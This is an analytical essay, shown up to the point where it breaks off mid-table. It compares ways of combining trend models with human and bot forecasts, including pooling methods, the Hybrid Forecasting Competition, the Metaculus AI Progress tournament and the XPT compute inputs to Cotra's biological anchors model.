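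Experts can contribute judgment without making a forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it needs customizing. The researchers then used the records of older technologies to convert those ratings into a rate of cost reduction. When they checked the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs. This is encouraging, but three technologies is a small test, and wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily than narrow ones.

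The method assumes that the formula has the right parts and that the analyst knows how they are correlated. The second assumption is easy to get wrong. Suppose growth in spending and growth in algorithmic efficiency each have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.0. But better algorithms might attract more investment, and if the two are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 1.4. A model that draws them independently would then greatly underestimate the chance of very fast or very slow growth.

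### Pooling the two forecasts

An organizer can instead keep the model and the panel apart until both have produced a forecast, then average the results. A linear pool averages the probabilities:

pooled probability = w × model's probability + (1 − w) × panel's probability

With equal weights, w is one half, and the example gives (50 + 16)/2 = 33 percent.

A log-odds pool, or logarithmic pool, averages the logarithms of the odds, where an event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). In the example, the model's odds are 1 and the panel's are 0.189. Averaging their logarithms is equivalent to taking the square root of their product, which is 0.434. This converts to a probability of 0.434/1.434, or 30 percent.

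The difference between 33 and 30 percent hardly matters, but the two methods can give very different probabilities for unlikely events. For the chance that the quantity shrinks, the linear pool gives 8 percent and the log-odds pool gives 2 percent. An equally weighted linear pool can never fall below half of the higher probability, however confident the other source is. A very confident source moves a log-odds pool much further. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1 percent and 50 percent, which have a log-odds pool of about 3 percent, compared with a linear average of 25 percent. If either source gives a probability of exactly zero, the log-odds pool is also zero, so one careless forecast can override all the others.

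Linear pooling makes most sense when one of the sources is right and nobody knows which. If the right answer is equally likely to be 50 percent or 16 percent, the correct forecast is 33 percent. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses a similar case, in which one expert says 1 percent, another says 10 percent, and the listener doesn't know which to trust. The linear pool is 5.5 percent and the log-odds pool is 3.2 percent.

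Log-odds pooling makes more sense if both sources have useful but incomplete evidence. Evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, because a clue that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't doubles the odds, whatever they were before. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* therefore interprets the log-odds pool as an average of the sources' evidence, and cites two studies in which this pool performed very well on real data. Taking an average rather than a sum assumes that much of the evidence overlaps, which is probably true of a trend model and a panel that has been reading about the same AI systems.

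A linear pool averages the sources' whole distributions. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, gives its variance as the average of the sources' variances plus a term for their disagreement. In the example, the average variance is (0.49 + 1)/2 = 0.745. Each source's mean is half a doubling from the pooled mean of 1.5, so the disagreement term is 0.5² = 0.25. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 0.995, or about 1.0, the same as the panel's.

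Log-odds pooling works the same way for several outcomes as for two. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) takes one forecast of 60, 36 and 4 percent and another of 75, 5 and 20 percent, and writes them as odds of 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Multiplying each pair and taking square roots gives 15:3:2, or 75, 15 and 10 percent. Doing this for every possible amount of growth in the two-year example gives a normal distribution with a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 0.81. This combined forecast is closer to the trend model's forecast because that forecast was narrower.

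This distribution gives a 34 percent chance of more than fourfold growth, while pooling the two yes-or-no forecasts gave 30 percent. Both are valid. They differ because a log-odds pool, unlike a linear pool, depends on how the organizer divides the outcomes before pooling. A tournament that uses log-odds pooling should therefore set the procedure in advance.

According to *Forecast combinations*, the linear pool's extra width can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident, but can make the result underconfident when they are already well calibrated. Carlini's readers gave ranges that were much too narrow, so pooling their forecasts linearly might help.

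Combining forecasts also requires choosing how much weight to give each one. Studies have repeatedly found that equal weights beat more sophisticated ones. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle, since it seems obvious that a better source should count for more. The usual explanation is that estimating weights from a short record adds more error than the better weights remove. Equal weights are a sensible default for AI forecasting because its record is short and conditions keep changing.

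Pooling also assumes that the panel has not already taken the trend into account. If the panel has seen the trend and moved to 31 percent, averaging again with the model's 50 percent gives 40 percent, which counts the trend twice.

### Asking only about departures from the trend

A panel doesn't have to forecast the quantity at all. The organizer can treat the trend model as the default and ask how likely it is to fail, and by how much. If d is the panel's probability of a departure, then

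probability of the event = (1 − d) × probability if the trend holds + d × probability if it doesn't

Suppose the panel gives a 20 percent chance that the trend's slope halves from now on. With the halved slope, the expected growth over two years is one doubling. If the standard deviation is still 0.7 doublings, the chance of more than fourfold growth falls from 50 percent to 7.7 percent. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 7.7, or about 42 percent.

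That is much higher than either pool because the panel's two answers reflect different views, not because of the arithmetic. The panel originally expected only 1 doubling, so a halved slope was its central forecast. To stay consistent with its original 16 percent, it would have to give halving about an 81 percent chance. If it says 20 percent instead, the question may have led it to treat the trend as normal and to think that a departure needs a special reason.

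Forecasters who think about what could break a trend may produce better reasons than those who just write down a number. A report in Quartz describes one such break in early 2021, when the soaring cost of polysilicon caused solar prices to rise slightly after years of decline. A forecaster who follows the industry might have foreseen the shortage from information about polysilicon supplies that a fitted curve doesn't contain.

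The disadvantage is that the answer depends heavily on which departures the organizer asks about. If the slope halves after one year instead of immediately, the answer rises from 42 percent to 45. With immediate halving, it rises to 46 if the panel also moves 10 percent of its probability from the original trend to a slope 50 percent steeper. An organizer who asks only about slowdowns will get forecasts that are too low, even from a panel with perfect judgment.

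The table compares the results. The third row shows the result if the panel moves halfway toward the trend, and the last row uses the panel that gives a 20 percent chance of an immediate halving.

| Forecast | Chance of more than fourfold growth | Chance that the quantity shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Trend model alone | 50% | 0.2% |
| Panel alone | 16% | 16% |
| Panel after seeing the trend | 31% | 7% |
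| Equal linear pool | 33% | 8% |
| Equal log-odds pool | 30% | 2% |
| Trend with a possible departure | 42% | 2% |

### Having forecasters build the model

In the most thorough combination, forecasters build the trend model themselves. They choose the data and the shape of the curve, decide what might speed up or slow down the trend, and give each effect a probability distribution. They then run the model many times and compare the results with what they would have predicted without it. If the two differ, they either find a mistake in the model or change their minds. The AI Futures Project builds its timeline models in roughly this way.

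Every trend model involves judgment. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolyzers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. Their cost falls as manufacturers gain experience, but an analyst has to decide whether experience in one country or with one design lowers costs for others. Different reasonable choices led to materially different projections, even with the same assumed learning rate. Forecasters who build the model have to make these choices openly and can attach probabilities to them.

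The method assumes that the builders are good at both jobs, which few people are. It also removes the independent check that pooling provides. Someone who already expects rapid progress can keep adjusting a flexible model until it predicts the same, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the conclusion came from the data. Testing the model on older data helps, but less than it seems to, because the builders usually know what happened next.

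### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

There is much more evidence about showing and pooling than about the other methods. Much of it comes from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA started in 2017 as a successor to the tournament in which Tetlock identified superforecasters. Research teams built systems in which people and statistical models answered the same questions, such as what petrol would cost in Nairobi or how many people Boko Haram would kill in a month. The rules barred researchers from choosing or tuning a model by hand for a particular question. The organizers scored forecasts with the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

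The models did not do very well in the first trial, in 2018. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, analysed 156 questions and almost 49,000 forecasts from a system they had helped to build. Among volunteers, those who saw only the question had an average Brier score of 0.30. The average was 0.25 for those who also saw a chart of past data, where there was one, and 0.37 for those who saw both the chart and a model's forecast. Forecasts seemed to improve with the chart but get worse when the model's forecast was added.

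It's hard to be confident in either effect. Only about a third of the questions had a chart, and the volunteers in the chart group also did better on questions without one. The team had also added paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to every group except the chart group. After adjusting for such differences, Beger and Ward still found that charts helped and model forecasts hurt, but both effects were tiny compared with the differences between individual forecasts.

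People may not have used the model. On the ten questions where it did best, volunteers who had seen its forecast did worse than volunteers who had not. Those who had seen it would have done well if they had moved their own forecasts far enough toward it.

Accuracy varied a lot between types of question:

| Subject | Questions | Model | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests and violence, five possible answers | 4 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
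| Protests and violence, two possible answers | 7 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Killings by Boko Haram | 2 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Food prices | 3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Oil production | 5 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The model tended to do better when the data came as a list of separate events that someone had to add up to see a trend. People did better on food prices and oil, where they could look up recent figures and read the news between monthly updates. The model sometimes had old or incorrect data. For oil production, it used a substitute source because the official figures were in PDF files that were hard for software to read. Each row has two to seven questions, so luck could explain some of these differences.

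The second trial, reported in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), was larger and better designed. It used 398 questions from April to November 2019, which stayed open for an average of 87 days. The team randomly assigned 547 paid participants to one of three groups. One saw historical data, another also saw a model's forecast, and the third could adjust the model. Charts and model forecasts were available for 177 of the questions. IARPA's evaluators ran a separate control group of 538 people, who saw neither the charts nor the model forecasts.

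The team's best official system scored 0.307, compared with 0.340 for the best control system, an improvement of about 10 percent. Better statistics for combining people's forecasts accounted for 31 percent of that gain. Adding the team's own forecasters to those in the control group accounted for another 66 percent, and including the models' forecasts in the final average accounted for only the last 3 percent. Some of the added forecasters had seen model forecasts, so this breakdown doesn't show how much the models helped in total.

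A more direct comparison used only questions for which the team's strongest model had a forecast. The aggregate forecast from people who could see model forecasts had a 6 percent better Brier score than the aggregate from people who could not, and adding the model's forecast to the average improved the score by another 2 to 3 percent. None of these improvements was statistically significant by itself, but they were consistent through the competition.

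The benefit of seeing a model also depended on skill. The average participant who saw one did no better than the average control participant, but the best quarter did. Participants rarely used the controls for adjusting the model, and having them did not clearly improve accuracy. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that forecasters need enough expertise to know when to use a model's forecast.

The case for pooling is that people and models often did badly on different questions. On 153 questions, the best model beat the average person and came slightly behind the best aggregate of people who had not seen a model, but the correlation between the model's scores and the aggregate's was only 0.3. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting whether the model or the aggregate would do better. Their system as a whole was most accurate on questions with two possible answers and least accurate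 on those whose answers had no natural order, but they found no consistent differences by topic, region or duration.

The researchers' best pool gave a model's forecast as much weight as the forecasts of eight average people on questions with a data series, and four on other questions. Models were more valuable when there were fewer people. When the researchers randomly removed participants from their data, aggregates that included model forecasts lost less accuracy than those that didn't. Simple models beat complex ones, and the best model averaged two standard methods for extending a series.

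Some of this should carry over to AI. Panels with AI expertise are small and there are many possible questions, so a trend forecast could be useful on questions that few people have answered. Superforecasters are more likely than the public to benefit from a chart. The warning about bad data also applies, since outsiders often have to guess how much compute a company used.

The size of the gains is a poor guide to what AI forecasters should expect, however. Most questions in the competition closed within months, while many important AI questions are about years from now. The competition's models were also generic programs that sometimes had only hours to process a new data source. An AI trend analyst can spend months on one series and knows what the numbers mean, but has far fewer data points. It isn't clear whether these differences would make showing forecasters a trend, or pooling it with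 their forecasts, more or less useful than it was in 2019.

### Past forecasts of technology costs

Energy technology is a closer comparison to AI hardware. The costs of solar panels and batteries have fallen along fairly regular curves, and researchers can now check past forecasts from both experts and trend models.

These models usually follow one of two laws. A generalized version of Moore's law has cost fall by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience:

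cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

If b is 0.32, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 percent. The two laws often give similar forecasts, because production of a successful technology tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years, Wright's law also predicts a 20 percent fall in cost every two years.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies by fitting each law to early data and forecasting the later data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The paper also used data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. It forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Even with more than thirty years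 of data, which few AI trends come close to having, the forecast was uncertain by a factor of two in either direction after about a decade and a factor of five after two decades.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared trend models of this kind with expert elicitation, in which researchers interview or survey specialists to get their probability distributions. They collected expert forecasts for six energy technologies and used four trend methods to produce forecasts from earlier years. They checked both sets against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts.

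The trend models forecast technology costs better than the experts did, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC. The models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were too narrow, and the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The same problem may continue, since expert forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies also generally had narrower ranges than the models'.

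Experts may also have been too cautious. Ajay Gambhir, who studies technology costs, told Quartz that experts who predict an 80 percent fall in costs over ten years risk being "laughed out of the room", even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. However, Trancik and colleagues note that past forecasts overestimated nuclear power and some forms of carbon capture, while underestimating renewable energy.

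A model can still produce pessimistic forecasts if its assumptions are pessimistic. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most models of the whole energy economy have overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how fast they would spread. These models rely heavily on outside cost projections, and *Clean technology cost projections* finds that many such projections are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries. The models that forecast more accurately than the experts were much simpler and took their rates of improvement from past data.

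Meng and colleagues caution against concluding that models are generally better. Their data covered only six technologies in one period, and many of the same policies and market forces affected the technologies' costs. Trancik and colleagues reviewed this and other early comparisons. They also found that models fitted to data had done better, and they called for tests on more data.

The result is most relevant to the price-performance of AI chips, another cost measure with a long history. It is less relevant to benchmarks and time horizons, which have short records and tests that keep changing. The experts were specialists, not superforecasters, so the study can't show how a forecasting panel would have done. When the energy trends were wrong, they were usually too slow, but OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute turned out to be far too fast, so a forecaster who had learned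 from solar power to trust trends would have badly overestimated its growth.

For five of the six energy technologies, the median forecasts from both the trend models and the experts were above the actual cost. A linear pool's median falls between the medians of its sources, so pooling these forecasts would also have given a median that was too high. Pooling worked better in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition because people and models tended to be wrong on different questions. If AI forecasters and trend analysts are missing the same change, averaging their forecasts won't reveal it.

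## The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, and some of the questions covered the hardware trends that analysts chart. Hypermind, a French forecasting company, ran questions in parallel. The contracts were worth $100,000 for Metaculus and $121,124 for Hypermind, according to two funding records, Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2019) and *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2021). Hypermind's contest had 26 questions and almost €6,000 in prizes, according to ActuIA, a French news site about AI. The main public analysis covers only the Metaculus forecasts.

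Metaculus opened its tournament in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes and three rounds of about 30 questions each, for the short, medium and long term. Forecasters had two months for each round. To compete for the largest prize pool, $20,000, they had to forecast every question in the tournament. Rules like these encourage people to answer many questions and spend little time on each, which Sempere complained about.

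### The hardware questions

The tournament had four types of question: AI benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of new research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The hardware questions included Metaculus's *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*, which covered the best graphics chips (GPUs) on sale on certain dates. G3D Mark scores 3D graphics performance, so the question tracked graphics performance per dollar rather than FLOP per dollar. Metaculus's *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)* covered the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest known supercomputers. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. Other questions covered the fastest single machine, the US share of the list's total, and the most compute used to train an AI model, measured in petaFLOPS-days.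 One petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Quantity | Date | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPUs, G3D Mark per dollar | June 2021 | 62.9 | 40.8 |
| Best GPUs, G3D Mark per dollar | January 2022 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| TOP500 total, exaFLOPS | June 2021 | 3.17 | 2.80 |
| TOP500 total, exaFLOPS | November 2021 | 3.95 | 3.04 |
| TOP500 total, exaFLOPS | November 2022 | 5.42 | 4.86 |
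| Fastest supercomputer, exaFLOPS | November 2022 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Largest AI training run, petaFLOPS-days | January 2022 | 16,229 | 13,542 |
| Largest AI training run, petaFLOPS-days | February 2023 | 57,278 | 31,713 |

All eight medians were too high, and the GPU forecasts missed by the most. Performance per dollar fell because prices rose sharply. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) attributes the price increase to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The crowd had given only a 2 percent chance that the January 2022 figure would be below 40. By the next date that Metaculus resolved, the figure had climbed back to 80.1.

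In ActuIA's interview *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, Hypermind's head, Émile Servan-Schreiber, argued that collective human judgment is most useful when the world changes abruptly and past data become obsolete. The GPU shortage was such a change. Graphics cards were already scarce when people made these forecasts in early 2021, but the crowd still greatly overestimated future performance per dollar.

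The supercomputer forecasts look more like ordinary optimism about growth. In Metaculus's *What will the mean of the year-over-year growth rate* (2019), a different crowd expected the TOP500 total to grow by an average of 51 percent a year over the three years to November 2023, but it grew by 38 percent. On a longer-range question that is still open, Metaculus's forecasters gave a median of about 50 exaFLOPS for the fastest machine in June 2030. To reach that from 1.1 exaFLOPS in November 2022, performance would have to double every 16 or 17 months, whereas at 38 percent annual growth it would double every 26.

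### What the bias test measures

In his analysis for Open Philanthropy, Prieto counted 111 questions, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. To see whether forecasters tended to expect too much progress or too little, he took the Metaculus Prediction for each question when forecasting closed and found where the outcome fell in that distribution. The Metaculus Prediction is an aggregate that gives more weight to people with better records. The TOP500 total for November 2021, for example, came in at the 7th percentile, meaning that the predicted chance of a total that low or lower was 7 percent.

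If forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles spread out evenly. Clustering at high percentiles means forecasters underestimated progress, and clustering at low percentiles means they overestimated it. On tests where a lower score is better, Prieto reversed the scale so that a high percentile always meant faster progress.

He used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual spread of percentiles and an even one, and found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions. But the forecasters had made opposite errors on different types of question, and these largely cancelled out in the pooled data.

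| Type of question | Resolved | Outcome above the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 20 |
| Compute | 10 | 2 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 2 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and paper counts. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain the error. The benchmark bias is clearer in the tails of the forecasts than in the table. Fifteen of the 32 outcomes were above the forecasts' 75th percentile, compared with the eight or so expected from a calibrated crowd.

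Prieto found a statistically significant difference between benchmarks and the other question types, except perhaps economic indicators. His tests treated the questions as independent, but many were the same question with a different date. The ten compute questions covered only five quantities. The two outcomes above the median were both about the US share of supercomputing, which could rise without any growth in computing power.

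The test also measures how surprising an outcome was given the forecast, not the size of the error. On COCO, a test of how well software finds objects in pictures, the median forecast for June 2021 was 57.4 and the outcome was 58.7. The error was only 2 percent, but the outcome fell at the 97th percentile of the forecast because the crowd was so sure nothing would change. The median for the largest training run by February 2023 was 81 percent too high, yet the outcome fell at the 29th percentile because the forecast was so wide. "Underestimated benchmarks" therefore means that forecasters were too confident that scores would stay close to the existing record, though they were usually not off by many points.

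Several of the benchmark misses followed the same pattern. As months passed without a new record, the crowd moved toward expecting no change, and then a paper beat the record after forecasting had closed. One of these benchmarks was PASCAL-Context, which tests how well software labels every part of an image. Prieto thought the new score was totally unsurprising to anyone who looked at the trend over several years. On paper counts, the crowd made the opposite mistake, predicting that exponential growth would continue when it slowed. A chart of the long-run trend would probably have improved the benchmark forecasts but not the paper-count forecasts.

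### How good the forecasts were

The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. A score of zero here is equivalent to "chance", a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range the question allows. About 70 percent of the forecasts beat chance, but this figure is hard to interpret because even a perfect forecast doesn't always do so. For example, a forecast that gives each total of two dice its correct probability beats an even spread on only two thirds of rolls, because it gives the rarer totals less probability than an even spread does.

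The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 is also less informative because scores depend on the range of answers a question allows. If that range doubles and the forecast stays the same, the even spread becomes half as dense and the forecast's score rises by the logarithm of two. With natural logarithms, that is 0.69, about the tournament's average score. Prieto suggests that the tournament's questions may have been harder or attracted less careful forecasting, despite the prize money.

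A few questions strongly affected the average score. The two on GPU prices scored −8.07 and −5.67, and without them the average would have been 0.93. Four questions on which a benchmark record hardly moved supplied half of all the points. Scores did not differ measurably with the length of the forecast (four months to two years) or the number of forecasters (25 to 100).

Metaculus's own review of 152 AI questions, including those from this tournament, used the continuous ranked probability score, which limits the effect of a single bad miss. It treats each threshold the answer might cross as a yes-or-no question and averages the Brier scores. Lower scores are better. The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for an even spread. On actual yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Metaculus had an obvious interest in a good result, but its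 review makes a fair case that the crowd did much better than chance. Beating chance is a weak test, though, and neither review compared the crowd with a simple trend line.

### An earlier series with AI safety experts

Metaculus had run a smaller series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, on a separate part of its site. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, which is close to what people who want to combine the two fields have in mind. By 2023, 34 of the questions had resolved. On the 11 with numerical answers, the average log score was 1.766, far above the tournament's 0.701, and Prieto found no sign of bias. The 23 yes-or-no questions gave very weak evidence that the forecasters were underconfident.

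The difference in scores may not be due to the experts, because the two groups answered different questions, with different ranges and at different times. The 2021 GPU shortage also did not affect the earlier series. That series had only eleven questions, which is very few for a score this volatile. Scores in the tournament had a standard deviation of about 2.2, and if the earlier ones varied as much, their average would have a standard error of about 0.65. The gap between the two averages is 1.07, so luck could explain a good part of it. To find out whether experts help, an organizer would have to assign people to mixed and unmixed groups at random and give both groups the same questions.

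### Were these the right things to measure?

Prieto raises but doubts the idea that AI is getting better at tests faster than it affects the world, which would fit fast progress on benchmarks and slower growth in everything else. One reason for doubt is that some of the other measures have little to do with AI. For example, most TOP500 machines run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs.

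His objection to the TOP500 is convincing. As RAND notes in one of its own forecasting questions, the list ranks machines by LINPACK, a test of solving linear equations, and covers only commercially available systems that its compilers know about. Companies that build large AI clusters don't have to submit them. Forecasting the list's total performance also largely means predicting when a few huge machines will be ready. The fastest supercomputer in November 2022 was new that year and accounted for 1.1 of the 1.8 exaFLOPS the list had gained in twelve months.

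Six of the ten compute questions used the TOP500. Two more used G3D Mark per dollar, which changes with demand from gamers and cryptocurrency miners. Epoch AI now has a much better measure for this purpose, based on prices and sales of 24 AI chips. Only the other two questions asked about the largest training run. One of them, for February 2023, resolved at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, when the median forecast was about 5 × 10^24. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and did not release it until March 2023. Later outside estimates put that run at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the median forecast. The crowd therefore underestimated the largest run that had taken place, even though its forecast was too high for the runs made public by then. So the tournament is weak evidence that forecasters expect too much growth in AI compute.

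Prieto also objects that a count of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Deadlines can't explain most of the misses, because the forecasts were worse over longer periods, when seasonal effects should even out. For papers on language processing, the median forecast was 13 percent too high over six months, 19 percent over one year and 23 percent over two. Growth had slowed, but paper counts are still a poor proxy for progress, since benchmark scores were beating expectations over the same years.

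Bad proxies matter less if the aim is to study forecasters. The TOP500 is a long, public series, and forecasters competing for money repeatedly overestimated it. This is a little evidence of how a crowd forecasts a hardware trend, whatever the machines are used for. However, most of the outcomes were due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT, so forecasters today have a different recent past to extrapolate from.

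### Metaculus in 2026

Metaculus now also runs contests for AI forecasting bots. A typical bot searches the news, asks a language model several times for a probability, and combines the answers. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments that compare language models with people.

In the main comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. For yes-or-no questions, the bots' score is

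100 × ln(bots' probability of the actual outcome / professionals' probability of it)

so zero is a tie and a negative number means that the professionals did better. The bots averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 percent more probability. The score was −1.25 in spring 2026, and then −0.26 in the summer, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. Neither 2026 gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. The best individuals are still human, with professionals in the top four places when Metaculus ranks everyone separately.

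Other comparisons give similar results. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a tie on a separate benchmark, although the superforecasters last made forecasts there in 2024. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in August 2026. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete with the best human forecasters.

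Bots could make it much cheaper to combine trend data with forecasts. The most successful bot makers in an autumn 2025 contest reported spending about $1.40 per question. At that price, forecasting all 111 questions in the AI Progress tournament would cost about $155, and a bot could update its answers every week. Forty percent of the 15 best makers said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7 percent of the lower-ranked prizewinners. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that bots can use a data series. Researchers could also run experiments more easily by testing the same bot with and without a trend line on hundreds of questions. IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition needed more than a thousand paid participants to make that kind of comparison.

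The spring questions all resolved within about five months and covered topics from elections to petrol prices, so a tie on them is weak evidence about forecasts of AI hardware in 2030. Bots can also share a bias. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus advises them to lean toward the status quo, on the grounds that change is usually slow. The 2021 benchmark forecasts went wrong by giving the status quo too much weight. Adding more bots doesn't remove such errors. In Wilson's analysis, a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten.

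Much of the remaining cost comes from work that bots have not yet taken over, such as choosing a measure that tracks AI and keeping its data current. The choice of measure was the biggest problem with the tournament's hardware questions, and cheaper forecasts of the TOP500 would not have helped anyone learn more about AI.

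## Superforecasters' compute forecasts in two AI timeline models

The hardware questions in the Metaculus tournament were mostly about supercomputers and graphics cards. In 2022 another tournament asked about quantities more directly related to AI, such as how much the most expensive training run would cost. Its organizers then put the superforecasters' answers into two models that estimate when developers could build transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Both models gave much later dates with the superforecasters' numbers than with their original inputs, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending on training to grow very slowly, though it has grown very fast so far.

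### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its organizer was the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, and its main purpose was to get probabilities for disasters such as nuclear war or human extinction from AI. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts on these dangers. (Published accounts disagree on which group had 80 members and which had 89.)

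Karger describes the format in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams and revised their forecasts. The organizers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

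Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050. Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis written with the institute, that the tournament therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The tournament also gave prizes for good written arguments. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully, but it also rewards correctly guessing the group's opinion when the group is wrong.

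Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side's arguments materially changed the other's views in four months. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time their memory of the question's details had faded. Another commenter pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

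Everyone had to answer the questions about disasters, but each person received only a random selection of the 45 shorter-range questions, which included those on computing. Each computing question used in the models drew answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts, of whom only about six specialized in AI. The "expert" results below therefore come mostly from people who study other risks or existential risk in general.

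### How the biological anchors model works

The better known of the two models comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train TAI with 2020 methods, then estimated when a developer could afford that much. The blog Cold Takes considered this the best available method for estimating when TAI would arrive, while acknowledging that it had little history.

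Cotra estimated the requirement using the brain as a proof of concept, as Epoch AI puts it in a guide to the model. She began with the number of operations a brain performs per second and combined it with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. These include the computation a brain does over a human lifetime, all the computation done over the course of evolution, the power of the adult brain, and the amount of information in the genome. The estimates vary widely. The evolution anchor has a median of about 10^41 FLOP, while Erdil's estimate for 30 years of one person's learning was 10^24. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one very wide probability distribution.

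The three trends in effective compute (spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency) determine when a developer can afford the requirement. The model's output for a year is

probability = share of the requirement distribution that is no larger than the effective compute affordable that year

Suppose a developer could pay for 10^30 FLOP in some future year, and better algorithms had cut compute requirements a hundredfold since 2020. The developer could then meet any requirement up to 10^32 FLOP in 2020 terms. If 30 percent of Cotra's distribution lies below 10^32 FLOP, the model assigns that year a 30 percent probability.

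This is the probability that enough compute is affordable, not that TAI exists. Cotra thought the model would overestimate the chance of TAI in the first few years, because developers would also need data, testing and regulatory approval. She thought it would underestimate the chance after about 50 years, because by then someone might have found a different way to build TAI. She used the output as a rough estimate of the probability of TAI for dates 10 to 50 years ahead.

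### The three compute questions

Three XPT questions corresponded to the three trends. Forecasters estimated how much a developer would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They estimated the lowest price, on the same dates, of one GFLOPS (10^9 operations per second) on a widely used processor. They also estimated how much training efficiency on ImageNet, the measure Hernandez and Brown had used, would have improved since AlexNet by the end of 2024 and 2030.

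In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median answers into the units of Cotra's model. The doubling times come from comparing the median for 2024 with the median for the last date in each question.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
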